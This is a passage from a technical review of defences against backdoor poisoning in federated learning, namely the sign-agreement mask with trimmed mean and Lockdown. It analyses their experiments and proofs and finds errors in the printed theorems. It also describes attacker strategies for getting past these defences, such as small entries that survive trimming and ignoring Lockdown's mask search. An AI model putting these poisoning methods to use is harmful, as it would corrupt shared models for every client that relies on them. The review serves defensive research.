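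These are good results, and many papers on defences don't test an adaptive attacker at all. But this attacker seems badly designed. It makes its entries larger on coordinates where most clients agree, and trimming works best there because an exaggerated entry goes to the end of the sorted list and the server drops it.

A more sensible attacker would instead look for weights on which the honest clients lean slightly its way, add its own votes to get them past the threshold, and keep its entries small enough to survive trimming. Suppose the four honest clients in the five-client example send −0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the attacker sends 0.02. The honest average is negative, but four of the five signs are positive, so the weight passes the mask. Trimming drops the −0.05 and the attacker's 0.02, and the weight still rises by 0.01. Wang and colleagues do not report an attack like this. An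 attacker would need to know the honest updates to aim it precisely, but it could probably estimate some of the signs by training on its own ordinary data.

### How many attackers, and how uneven the data

With the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 0% to 20%. The ASR was 0.1% at both 15% and 20%, and accuracy fell from 68.7% with no attackers to 67.7% at 20%. They did not report results above 20%, although their threat model allows any share below half.

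The defense may start to fail soon after that. With 20 clients and a trim level of 0.25, the server drops the five highest and five lowest entries for each weight. If six attackers all send huge values in the same direction, one of these values survives trimming and can dominate the average of the ten remaining entries. On any weight where the 14 honest clients agree on the sign, the vote is at least 14–6, so the mask lets the averaged update through at τ = 0.2.

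This could happen even if only 20% of all clients are malicious. A server that draws 20 clients at random from a pool of 100 will then get six or more attackers in about 17% of rounds. The defender should therefore set α for the worst round it expects, not the average one, although a higher α discards more honest entries.

Wang and colleagues also varied how unevenly they split the CIFAR-10 data.

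| Data on each client | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 85.7 | 0.0 |
| β = 1.0 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| β = 0.5 | 67.7 | 0.1 |
| β = 0.2 | 63.2 | 0.1 |

The protection held at every level. This is encouraging because uneven data makes honest clients disagree more, which could have made the attackers' votes decisive. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points between β = 1.0 and β = 0.2, but it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the mask, because FedAvg also tends to lose accuracy as data becomes more uneven and the paper gives no FedAvg results for the same splits. The first row is not a fair comparison with the others because its clients have the full dataset, and so far more data to train on.

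Making a pixel trigger two or four times larger barely changed the ASR, which rose from 0.1% to 0.3%.

### Later tests

Only its designers seem to have published tests of the invariant aggregator. Dao and colleagues did not include a sign-agreement mask among the defences they compared in their 2025 suite. However, later work has tested the trimmed mean and FLTrust, which gives some idea of how much the original comparison depends on its set-up.

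Later results for the trimmed mean are mostly as bad or worse. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues found that the edge-case attack succeeded 57.3% of the time against trimming, compared with 46.6% against FedAvg. A fixed pixel pattern succeeded 82.6% of the time against trimming and 58.2% against FedAvg. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reported a better result, in which trimming cut the ASR from 94.9% to 49.8%, but there were only four clients, so the server averaged just the middle two values. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which tested network intrusion detection, found that neither the trimmed mean nor FLTrust stops strong targeted backdoors.

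FLTrust did much better in *Defending the Edge*, where its ASR on CIFAR-10 averaged 11.0% over six attacks, compared with 57.4% in Wang and colleagues' table. That test used different attacks and distributed data evenly among clients, which makes a trusted reference more representative of honest updates. FLTrust's large disadvantage against the invariant aggregator may therefore be specific to uneven data and edge-case triggers.

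Newer attacks optimise the trigger instead of using a fixed one. Dao and colleagues tested two of these, A3FL and IBA, and both succeeded 100% of the time against the trimmed mean. Wang and colleagues tested only triggers fixed in advance, and one version of their paper leaves to future work invisible triggers, which spread small changes over all of an input's features. An optimised trigger could be a particular problem for a sign-agreement mask, because the attacker can search for a pattern that the model already partly responds to. The backdoor might then need fewer changes that honest clients would vote against.

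## What has been proved about the sign-agreement mask

In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues write that the invariant aggregator "provably mitigates backdoor attacks". In their proof, Theorem 10 covers one weight in one round of training, and Theorem 11 extends the result to the whole model over many rounds. A final inequality gives a lower bound on the loss on backdoor inputs, based on the model's position.

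The reasoning in the first step is mostly sound and explains why the mask and the trimmed mean work better together. However, the probabilities in the theorem are wrong, and the other two steps guarantee almost nothing for a network with millions of weights.

### The assumptions

Write wᵢ* for the weights at which honest client i's loss is lowest, W* for the set of these minima and w′ for the weights at which the attackers' loss is lowest. Wang and colleagues assume:

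- **Bounded heterogeneity.** The honest clients' minima are at most a distance δ apart, so ‖wᵢ* − wⱼ*‖ ≤ δ. More uneven data makes δ larger.
- **Separable minima.** The attackers' minimum is not among the honest ones, so w′ ∉ W*.
- **Gaussian gradient noise.** Client i's entry at coordinate k is gᵢₖ = μᵢₖ + εᵢₖ, where μᵢₖ is the true value and the sampling error εᵢₖ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σᵢₖ.

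The researchers checked the second assumption with five honest clients. They trained a shared model, let each client fine-tune it for one round, and found that w′ was not in W*. This is a weak check, because two separately trained models with millions of parameters practically never have identical weights. Comparing δ with the distance from w′ to the honest minima would be more useful, but they do not report this.

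The third assumption matters because noise can flip the sign of an honest client's entry. Let p be the highest probability of a flip among the honest clients. With Gaussian noise, p depends only on the size of the true gradient relative to the noise. It is 0.05 if the gradient is 1.64 times the noise's standard deviation and 0.31 if the gradient is half the standard deviation. On a flat coordinate, where the gradient is close to zero, p approaches 0.5 and an honest client's vote is nearly random.

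### One weight in one round

Theorem 10 applies to weights that all the honest clients push in one direction and the attackers push in the other, so that (wₖ − wᵢₖ*)(wₖ − w′ₖ) ≤ 0 for every honest client i. It also requires the trim level α to be at least the share of attackers and less than half, and the masking threshold to be τ = 1 − 2α.

The first condition is restrictive when data is uneven. If a weight lies between two honest clients' best values, one client's update will move it in the attackers' direction, and the theorem doesn't apply. This is probably common late in training, when most weights are close to values that suit some clients and not others.

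The proof works by counting signs. Wang and colleagues give no numerical example, so the one below and the probabilities after it are independent calculations. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious, with α = 0.25 and τ = 0.5. The server drops the five highest and five lowest entries for each weight.

If at least 15 of the 16 honest entries have the right sign, at most five entries, including the attackers', have the wrong one. Trimming drops all of these, so the weight can't move in the attackers' direction.

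The attackers succeed only if the weight passes the mask and most signs match theirs. Agreement above 0.5 requires at least 16 of the 20 signs to match, so 12 honest clients must flip to the attackers' sign. With fewer flips, either the mask zeroes the update or so many signs are correct that trimming removes every wrong entry.

Trimming alone is much easier to beat. It removes up to five wrong entries, enough for the four attackers and one honest flip. With two honest flips, one wrong entry survives and could outweigh the others, so the attackers need only 2 flips instead of 12. Against a plain average, with or without the mask, they need no flips, because one huge entry is enough.

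The main strength of this argument is that it holds regardless of what the attackers know or send. For example, if three attackers voted with the honest clients to keep a weight unmasked while the fourth sent a huge value in the other direction, trimming would still remove that value.

The counts of 12 and 2 are not quite comparable, though. Twelve flips guarantee that the attackers win, because then all ten entries left after trimming have the wrong sign. Two flips only make a win possible, because the one surviving wrong entry must outweigh nine right ones.

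### The printed probabilities

With N clients, N′ of them malicious, Theorem 10 gives these bounds:

probability of moving the honest way ≥ Σ (1 − p)ⁱ, for i from N − αN to N − N′

probability of moving the attackers' way ≤ Σ pⁱ, for i from (1 + τ)N/2 − N′ + 1 to N − N′

With trimming alone, the first bound is the same and the second sum starts at αN − N′ + 1.

The sums lack binomial coefficients. The term pⁱ is the probability that i particular clients flip, but any 12 of the 16 honest clients would do, and there are 1,820 ways to choose them. The formula also needs a factor for the clients that don't flip. If flips are independent and equally likely for every honest client, the probability of exactly i flips is

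C(16, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹⁶⁻ⁱ

where C(16, i) is the number of ways to choose i clients from 16.

The first formula is wrong because it can give probabilities greater than 1. It gives 1 + 1 = 2 without noise (p = 0) and 1.71 at p = 0.01.

The table compares the printed limits on failure with the probability of enough flips, in the example with 20 clients.

| Flip probability p | Mask and trimming, printed limit | Chance of 12 or more flips | Trimming alone, printed limit | Chance of 2 or more flips |
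|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.038 | 0.50 | over 0.999 |

At p = 0.3, the attackers win about 350 times as often as the printed limit allows. Since 12 flips guarantee that they win, this is a counterexample to the theorem as printed, not just a gap in its proof.

The success formula is also unreliable. At p = 0.05 it gives a lower bound of 0.90 on the probability of at most one flip, but that probability is actually 0.81. The bound is too high whenever p is below 1/16, which is where the defence should work best.

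The ranking of the methods stays the same for any kind of noise, even if the honest clients' errors are correlated. Twelve flips always include two flips, so the worst case for the combination can't be more likely than the worst case for trimming alone. The probabilities themselves depend on the errors being independent, and 12 flips could be much more likely than the table suggests if honest clients tend to make the same errors.

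A fairer comparison also favours the combination. If all the entries are the same size, the trimmed mean takes the attackers' sign once 11 of the 20 signs are wrong, which requires seven honest clients' signs to flip. At p = 0.3, the trimmed mean fails this way 18% of the time, against 0.027% for the combination. At p = 0.5, the trimmed mean fails 77% of the time and the combination 3.8%.

Even with a 3.8% chance in each round, the attackers would win about 11 or 12 times over 300 rounds on a flat coordinate, and the honest clients would almost never get enough votes to reverse those steps. Each step would be small, because trimming limits it to roughly the size of ordinary noise. The mask would therefore greatly slow the attack on such a weight but not stop it.

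Wang and colleagues accept that flatness can raise p. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random value strays far from its average, to derive an upper bound on p of σ²/γ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and γ is the size of the gradient. This bound exceeds 1 when σ is larger than γ, so it gives no information about flat coordinates.

They also suggest that more accurate gradient estimates would help, possibly by a lot. Suppose the true gradient is half the size of the noise. If each client then averages over four times as many examples, the noise halves and the flip probability falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The chance of 12 or more flips falls from about 1 in 2,800 to about 1 in 4 million.

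### Ties at the threshold

Theorem 10 is also inconsistent about agreement exactly equal to τ. If 15 honest clients have the right sign and one flips, the vote is 15–5 and agreement is exactly 0.5. The theorem counts this as a success, which requires the server to let the update through. But its figure of 12 flips for the attackers assumes that the server blocks a 15–5 vote in their favour.

The paper contains both rules. Its formula keeps a weight only if agreement is above τ, while the accompanying text masks a weight only if agreement is below τ. These are the consequences in the example:

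| | Agreement must exceed τ | Agreement may equal τ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest flips allowed for a guaranteed success | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of that at p = 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Honest flips the attackers need | 12 | 11 |
| Chance of that at p = 0.3 | 0.00027 | 0.0016 |

A slightly different τ wouldn't help, because with 20 non-zero votes agreement can only change in steps of 0.1.

Wang and colleagues claim that adding the mask reduces the chance of failure without reducing the chance of success. This is false under the strict rule, which lowers the guaranteed chance of success at p = 0.05 from 0.81 to 0.44. The claim holds under the other rule, but the attackers need one fewer flip. Either rule still protects far better than trimming alone.

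### From one weight to the whole model

Theorem 11 gives a minimum probability that the model is within √d · S of some honest minimum after T rounds, provided T is at least c/s. Here d is the number of weights, s and S are the smallest and largest non-zero steps that the server takes on any weight, and c is the largest distance between any weight's starting value and an honest client's best value for it.

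The proof works by counting steps. A weight needs at most c/s steps in the honest direction to reach its target, and any further honest steps can offset steps that the attackers win. The attackers might also win the last round, so the proof allows every weight to be off by one step, which gives a distance of √d · S over d weights.

The probability formula has an error in this count. After i honest steps, the weight can tolerate at most (i·s − c)/S steps in the attackers' direction. The printed formula instead uses this maximum as the minimum number of remaining rounds in which the attackers *don't* win.

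For example, suppose a weight starts 10 steps from its honest value and, over 100 rounds, takes 10 honest steps and 90 malicious ones, all of equal size. It ends 90 steps away. This counts as a success under the printed formula, because the required number of rounds without a malicious step is (10 − 10)/1 = 0.

Correcting the formula would not be enough, because extra honest steps don't offset later attacks. Once a weight has reached its honest value, ten more honest steps leave it near that value. If the attackers then win ten rounds in a row, the weight can end ten steps away, even though the formula counts the honest and malicious steps as cancelling out.

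The size of the model causes a more basic difficulty. Theorem 11 works out the probability that one weight succeeds and raises it to the power d to cover all the weights. ResNet-18, the network in the CIFAR-10 experiment, has about 11.7 million. If each weight had a 0.999999 chance of success, the chance for the whole model would be

0.999999^11,689,512 ≈ 0.000008

or about 1 in 120,000. For the guarantee to reach even 50%, each weight's chance of failure would have to be below about 6 in 100 million. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that weights succeed or fail independently, which does not follow from the three assumptions above.

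Flat coordinates make this much worse. At p = 0.5, even the more lenient rule for ties guarantees an honest step in only about 1 in 3,900 rounds. Over 300 rounds, a weight would have a 7.5% chance of getting even one such step. With ten such weights, each starting at least one step away, the guaranteed probability for the whole model would be below 1 in 100 billion.

Training could still succeed, because the theorem requires every weight to reach its best value, and a network can work well with many of its weights some way from theirs. The bound is too weak to determine whether the defence works.

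The distance in the theorem is also large. The square root of 11.7 million is about 3,419, so with a maximum step of 0.01 the model only has to be within about 34 of an honest minimum. Changing 1,000 weights by 0.05 each moves a model by only 1.6, so a backdoor that needed a change of that size would fit within the permitted distance.

### From distance to backdoor loss

The last result is meant to connect the model's position to the attack. Write L′(w) for the average loss on backdoor inputs, which is high when the model does not give them the attackers' label. Wang and colleagues state that

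L′(w) ≥ max(0, L′(w*) − γ(δ + √d · S))

for an honest minimum w*. The proof uses the mean value theorem. If a function's slope never exceeds γ, the function changes by at most γ for each unit of distance. The model is within √d · S of one honest minimum, and the honest minima are within δ of one another.

Here γ has to limit the slope of the backdoor loss everywhere between w* and w. In the rest of the paper, γ measures the flatness of an honest client's loss, which does not limit the backdoor slope because a direction can be almost flat for honest data and steep for backdoor inputs. Attackers benefit most from those directions.

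Even with a suitable γ, the bound is weak. Suppose an honest model assigns the attackers' label a probability of 1% on backdoor inputs, which gives a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. With S = 0.01 again and δ ignored, the bound is above zero only if γ is below about 0.13. At γ = 0.2 the bound is uninformative, because the loss is never negative anyway.

A high average loss also doesn't guarantee a low ASR. Suppose nine in ten backdoor inputs have a loss of 0.1, which means the model assigns about 90% probability to the attackers' label, and the remaining tenth have a loss of 11.1. The average loss is 1.2, but the attack succeeds on 90% of the inputs.

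### Settings the theorem does not cover

Wang and colleagues used a trim level of 0.25 throughout, for which Theorem 10 requires τ = 0.5. But they set τ to 0.2 in their CIFAR-10 experiment and 0.6 in the other two.

A threshold of 0.6 keeps the protection against attackers but can remove the guarantee of progress, because 4 attackers among 20 clients can stop a weight from updating even when all honest clients agree.

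A threshold of 0.2 causes the opposite problem. Suppose 14 honest clients have the right sign, and two others flip and join the four attackers. Agreement is 0.4, so the update passes the mask. Trimming removes only five of the six wrong entries, and the sixth could in principle outweigh the nine right entries that remain. The attackers need only two flips, as they do against trimming alone.

Such an outcome would require an unlikely set of values, and the mask would still block more evenly split votes. But the proof no longer distinguishes the two methods in the worst case. The experiment, not Theorem 10, therefore supports the defence's most impressive result, an attack success rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10.

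Another version of the paper used a different theorem, which bounds the error of the trimmed mean. It requires α, the fraction of entries the server drops from each end, to be more than eight times the share of malicious clients. Since α must be below 0.5, the theorem can't apply when more than about 6% of clients are malicious.

### Is the combination necessary, and is it enough?

Wang and colleagues conclude that both theory and experiments show the combination is "necessary and effective". Their argument does show that each part has a weakness the other can cover.

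Theorem 10 compares upper limits on failure. The limit is higher for trimming alone, but that doesn't prove that trimming alone fails or that a defence needs both the mask and trimming. Other methods can also stop the attack, as FLIP did on the phishing task. The other version of the paper calls the combination necessary "in some conditions", which is easier to justify.

The combination is not sufficient in general either. Theorem 10 guarantees protection for a weight only if the theorem's conditions hold and honest flips are rare enough. In the Twitter experiment, the attack success rate was still 29.6%, even though the threshold was stricter than the theorem requires.

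Later theory also gives reason to doubt that this kind of combination is enough. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by how far the average malicious update is from the average honest one. Defences that detect outliers or limit each client's influence work best against large deviations, while those that remove a backdoor afterwards, for example by further training on clean data, work best against small ones. The paper argues that any defence of the first kind that allows the model to learn must also let through a malicious update close enough to the honest ones.

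The mask and the trimmed mean both seem to belong to the first kind, so combining them would still leave this gap. However, Fenaux and colleagues argue for their propositions informally, and an update that gets through may not change the model enough to plant a backdoor. Overall distance is also a poor measure for a rule that counts signs, because two malicious updates equally far from the honest average could contradict very different numbers of honest votes.

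Their experiments are stronger evidence for the general point. The attacker they designed knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. It broke 13 defences with at most 4 malicious clients out of 20, sometimes with only one, but it did not break their three best combinations of the two kinds of defence, even with up to 8.

Those combinations need a clean dataset on the server, 1% to 4% the size of the training data, and many federated systems would not have one. They also close the gap completely only if the two defences' effective ranges overlap, which Fenaux and colleagues conjecture.

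Attackers with that much information could also exploit the number of weights in a large model, so a small probability of failure for each weight does not rule out an attack. If every weight in ResNet-18 met Theorem 10's conditions and had a flip probability of 0.3, enough honest clients would flip for the attackers to win on about 3,100 weights in each round. These would be different weights each time, and most would probably be useless for the backdoor, but attackers who could see the honest updates would know which weights they could win.

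Nobody seems to have published a corrected version of the theorems. The proceedings page for Wang and colleagues' paper lists no erratum, and the abstract of Wang's dissertation, *Invariant learning for learning in the wild* (2024), mentions no change to the proofs.

Two later defences also compare signs, but use them to judge whole clients. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) compares the signs of each update's most important entries with a common reference. It removes suspicious clients and limits the remaining updates to their median size. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) compares sign patterns built up over several rounds. Theorem 10 doesn't apply to either method, because its proof requires that the server can block one weight while accepting the rest of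 a client's update.

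## Confining each client to its own part of the model: Lockdown

The sign-agreement mask acts only after clients have sent their updates. Lockdown, the 2023 defence by Huang and colleagues, restricts clients during training. Each client trains only about a quarter of the model's weights and gradually adjusts that selection to suit its own data. Weights that respond to a trigger help only attackers, so few other clients should select them. After the last round, the server deletes every weight that too few clients selected.

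Lockdown responds to poison-coupling, the finding that backdoor weights in a finished federated model look much like the other weights. The server chooses which weights to delete by counting how many clients kept each one, regardless of its value.

### One round of training

Before training starts, each client i gets a mask mᵢ that covers 25% of the weights by default. (One table in the paper lists this as a sparsity of 0.25, another as 0.75.) Large layers keep a smaller share of their weights than small ones. When Huang and colleagues gave all layers the same share instead, main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 81.7%.

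All clients start with the same mask by default. The masks then drift apart, because each client swaps a few weights in every round. Write ρₜ for the share of each layer's weights that a client swaps in round t. A round has five steps:

1. The server sends client i the weights in its mask, mᵢ ⊙ w.
2. The client computes the gradient on its own data, including the entries for weights outside its mask. In each layer, it adds the share ρₜ₋₁ of weights with the largest gradients to its mask. It skips this step in the first round.
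3. The client trains as usual but changes only weights in the mask: wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · mᵢ ⊙ gᵢ.
4. In each layer, the client removes the share ρₜ of weights with the smallest absolute values from its mask.
5. The client sends its update and its new mask, and the server sets the new weights to w + (1/M) Σᵢ mᵢ ⊙ Δᵢ, where M is the number of clients.

For example, suppose a layer has six weights and a client's mask covers the first three, with values 0.40, −0.05 and 0.20. The gradients for the other three are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.10. If the client swaps one weight per round, it adds the fifth, which has the largest gradient. That weight starts from zero because the server sent only the weights in the mask. If training moves it to 0.15 and barely changes the others, the client drops the second weight, which has the smallest magnitude. The fifth weight might respond to the shape of a wing if the client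 is honest, or to the trigger if the client is an attacker.

In step 5, the formula uses the mask after pruning, as above, but the printed algorithm uses the mask from the start of the round, which would discard the first changes to newly added weights. The difference affects only the weights swapped in that round.

The swap rate falls smoothly to zero over T rounds:

ρₜ = ½ · ρ₀ · (1 + cos(πt/T))

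The default starting rate ρ₀ is 0.0001, so in a network of 6.57 million weights, a client swaps about 657 in the first round and about 66,000 over 200 rounds. That is 4% of the 1.64 million weights in its mask, so at least 96% of the starting mask remains at the end. Clients share nearly all their weights, which makes them much less isolated from one another than the name "Lockdown" suggests. The defence has to separate attackers from honest clients using the few weights that differ.

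### The final vote

After the last round, the server counts how many masks contain each weight. It keeps weight k if

Σᵢ mᵢₖ ≥ θ

and sets it to zero otherwise. Huang and colleagues call this step consensus fusion. Suppose there are five clients, the last of them malicious, and θ = 3. Each client's mask covers three of the five weights.

| Weight | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Attacker | Votes | Value before | Value after |
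|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Weight C is the ideal case, because only the attacker selected it and the vote removes it. The vote also removes weight D, which belongs to two honest clients with data the others lack. It keeps weight E only because the attacker voted for it.

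The attacker can change weight A in every round, and the vote leaves those changes in place because all the clients hold that weight. Lockdown therefore removes a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on weights that most honest clients did not keep.

The vote also improves the model's accuracy for a reason that has little to do with attackers. In one set of tests, it raised accuracy by up to 60 percentage points while lowering the ASR by up to 80. Accuracy presumably rose because about three quarters of the weights were outside every client's mask and still had their random starting values. No client trained with those weights switched on, so they add noise until the server deletes them.

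### Results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 network for 200 rounds with 40 clients, 4 of them malicious. The threshold θ was 20, half the clients, so the four attackers could save a weight from deletion only if at least 16 honest clients had also kept it. The attackers added a small plus sign to half their images and labelled those images "horse". Uneven data means a β of 0.5.

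The comparison included Krum, the trimmed mean and RFA. RFA replaces the average with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' models. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent.

| Server's rule | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 91.0 / 66.1 | 88.8 / 86.4 |
| Krum | 76.4 / 4.3 | 43.4 / 11.1 |
| RFA | 90.8 / 83.7 | 88.3 / 90.8 |
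| Trimmed mean | 90.9 / 61.7 | 88.3 / 84.6 |
| Lockdown | 90.1 / 7.1 | 86.1 / 3.4 |

Among these rules, only Lockdown combined a low ASR with accuracy close to FedAvg's. Part of its remaining ASR is ordinary error, since an unattacked Lockdown model still gave the attackers' label to 1.8% of triggered images on even data and 0.9% on uneven data. Lockdown also gave 83.7% of triggered images their true label on even data and 82.2% on uneven data, compared with 32.9% and 13.0% for FedAvg.

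The result didn't depend much on how many images the attackers altered. When they poisoned between 5% and 80% of their data, Lockdown's ASR ranged from 2.5% to 7.1% on even data and from 3.3% to 7.6% on uneven data. The 7.6% came when they poisoned only 5%. Huang and colleagues explain that attackers with few poisoned images select nearly the same weights as honest clients, which makes the vote less effective. The even-data results don't show this pattern.

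Small differences in these rates probably mean little. One ablation table gives Lockdown an ASR of 1.4% on even data, while the main table gives 7.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With no weights masked, Lockdown should behave like FedAvg, yet its ASR on uneven data was 70.3%, compared with 86.4% for FedAvg. Discrepancies like these could explain a gap of three or four points between two methods, but a gap of 80 points is far too large.

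Lockdown weakened as the number of attackers grew. With 40% of clients malicious, Huang and colleagues report that its ASR was at least 30 points below FedAvg's, but Lockdown's ASR could still be above 50%. If 16 of 40 clients are attackers and all of them keep a weight, it passes the vote when only four honest clients keep it too.

Lockdown did well against several other attacks:

| Attack | ASR, even data | ASR, uneven data |
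|---|---|---|
| Distributed trigger, one piece per attacker | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Neurotoxin, which avoids weights that honest clients change most | 2.6 | 1.8 |

When the researchers tested Lockdown against attackers who scale up their updates, they always combined it with a limit on each update's length. A mask controls which weights an update can change but not by how much, so Lockdown probably needs such a limit in practice.

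All of these triggers are patterns added to an image. The paper does not test natural triggers, such as those in the edge-case attack on the invariant aggregator, so the two defences' CIFAR-10 results are not directly comparable.

### Where the protection comes from

A test with frozen masks suggests that Lockdown does not work by giving attackers fewer weights to poison. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when Huang and colleagues varied the starting swap rate. The second column, calculated from the swap formula, gives the largest share of the starting mask that a client could replace during training.

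| Starting swap rate ρ₀ | Mask that can change | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 90.5 / 49.4 | 88.5 / 85.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.4% | 90.5 / 5.2 | 87.4 / 8.5 |
| 0.0001 (default) | 4% | 90.1 / 7.1 | 86.1 / 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 40% | 88.1 / 3.7 | 84.9 / 2.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 87.2 / 3.5 | 83.4 / 5.3 |
| 0.1 | all | 87.0 / 3.1 | 83.7 / 5.2 |

With frozen masks, every client trains the same quarter of the network and the backdoor survives. On uneven data, the ASR is 85.3%, almost the same as under FedAvg. When clients can swap just 0.4% of their masks, or about 6,600 weights each, the ASR falls to 8.5%.

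This fits the earlier evidence that a backdoor can depend on very few weights. Attackers who follow the procedure add the weights with the largest gradients on their poisoned data, and the backdoor seems to form in those weights. The final vote then removes it. However, the backdoor doesn't have to form there, because the attackers can also use the shared 96%.

The size of the mask matters as well:

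| Share of weights each client trains | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.0 / 68.4 | 89.1 / 70.3 |
| 80% | 90.9 / 61.1 | 88.4 / 52.6 |
| 50% | 91.0 / 10.9 | 87.1 / 14.1 |
| 25% (default) | 90.1 / 7.1 | 86.1 / 3.4 |
| 10% | 88.3 / 3.0 | 85.0 / 2.9 |

If the shared mask covers 80% of the network, it probably already includes most of the weights an attacker would want, and the vote won't remove them. With a 50% mask, the ASR on even data was already down to 10.9%, with no loss of accuracy.

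The choice of θ is less delicate, but a threshold that is too low leaves backdoor weights and untrained weights in the model, and one that is too high deletes weights that many honest clients need. The best value depends on the number of attackers, which the server doesn't know, so Huang and colleagues recommend setting θ to half the number of clients.

### What it costs, and why uneven data costs more

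On CIFAR-10 without attackers, Lockdown lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 90.0% on even data and from 89.0% to 85.6% on uneven data. These losses of 1.0 and 3.4 points are slightly larger than the losses of 0.9 and 2.7 points under attack.

Lockdown's accuracy fell further behind FedAvg's as the data became more uneven. With attackers present, the gap was 1.2 points at β = 0.8, 2.7 points at β = 0.5 and 3.7 points at β = 0.2, where Lockdown reached 80.6% and FedAvg 84.3%. Lockdown still protected against the backdoor at all three settings, with an ASR of 7.7% at β = 0.2.

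This happens for the same reason that the defence works. Clients add the weights with the largest gradients on their own data, so clients with different data choose different weights, whether or not they are malicious. At β = 0.2, many clients have hardly any images of some classes. A weight that helps recognise trucks may be useful to only a dozen clients, so a vote that requires 20 clients would delete it. Clients whose masks overlap less also learn less from one another during training.

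Huang and colleagues tested this by letting clients add weights at random instead of by gradient. On uneven data, using gradients rather than random choices lowered the ASR from 17.2% to 2.2%, but also lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 84.9%. The paper reports accuracy only for the whole test set, so, as with the sign-agreement mask, the average may hide a larger loss for clients with rare data.

Results on other datasets, all under attack with half the attackers' data poisoned, were mixed:

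| Dataset | FedAvg, even | Lockdown, even | FedAvg, uneven | Lockdown, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 90.0 / 85.1 | 88.7 / 4.4 | 89.2 / 87.9 | 87.1 / 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0 / 75.7 | 66.9 / 1.9 | 67.7 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 2.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.7 / 96.7 | 9.4 / 3.3 | 12.1 / 96.5 | 9.6 / 3.1 |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, Lockdown lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on even data and 3.9 on uneven data. On Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on even data, about a quarter of the 12.7% that FedAvg reached. The highest ASR, 15.6%, came from the FashionMNIST test, which used LeNet, a much smaller network.

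### Savings in communication

Unlike most defences, Lockdown reduces traffic between the clients and the server, because they send each other only the weights in each mask. With 40 clients, traffic fell from 2.10 GB to 0.525 GB per round. The finished model is also smaller, at a quarter of the size.

The 2.10 GB covers 40 clients each downloading and uploading 6.57 million weights at four bytes per weight, so the comparison seems to leave out the masks. Uploading them at one bit per weight would add about 33 MB per round, or 6% of Lockdown's traffic, and the saving would still be almost fourfold.

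Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Lockdown doesn't guarantee faster training. Current hardware speeds up networks with missing weights only if the gaps follow a regular pattern, with at most two non-zero values in every group of four, and Lockdown's masks don't follow this pattern. Step 2 also requires an extra pass over the client's data to compute the gradient. Since clients in the experiments made two training passes per round, this could increase their computation by up to half.

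### Attackers who know about Lockdown

The results so far assume that attackers search for their masks honestly. Huang and colleagues also tested two attacks in which the attackers don't, and both succeeded against the default settings.

The first attack ignores the mask search. It raised the ASR to 63.5% on even data and 86.3% on uneven data, close to the rates under FedAvg with no defence. A medium attacker can carry it out.

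Raising the starting swap rate to 0.1, a thousand times the default, brought the ASR back down to 3.5% and 4.6%. The researchers also recommend giving clients different starting masks. They tested this only together with the higher swap rate, and the ASR was 5.8% and 3.7%, so it is unclear whether different masks would be enough on their own.

The faster search lowers accuracy further. In the swap-rate table above, a rate of 0.1 gives 87.0% accuracy on even data and 83.7% on uneven data, 4.0 and 5.1 points below FedAvg under the same attack. Accuracy was somewhat better in the tests of the adaptive attack, at 88.5% and 85.7%. The losses usually reported for Lockdown, about one and three points, were therefore measured in settings that a fairly simple attack can defeat.

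The second attack assumes that the attacker knows which weights will survive the final vote. Its ASR was 44.7% on even data and 86.3% on uneven data. Huang and colleagues offer no remedy, but argue that an attacker would struggle to get this information because it would have to come from the server or other clients' masks. This argument is weaker at the default swap rate, where every client starts with the same mask and keeps at least 96% of it.

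Both attacks work because the server trusts clients to compute their own masks. The server can enforce the mask a client reports, but it can't tell whether the client followed the procedure to choose it, because the choice depends on the client's private data. The printed algorithm doesn't check the masks. A server could verify that each mask has the right size and changes by the right amount per round, but an attacker could pass both checks and still choose whichever weights it wanted.

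Lockdown has no robustness theorem, not even a limited one like those for the sign-agreement mask. Huang and colleagues write that they can't guarantee its security against attackers who alter their own training, and they leave further adaptive attacks to future work.

### Two pairs of identical results

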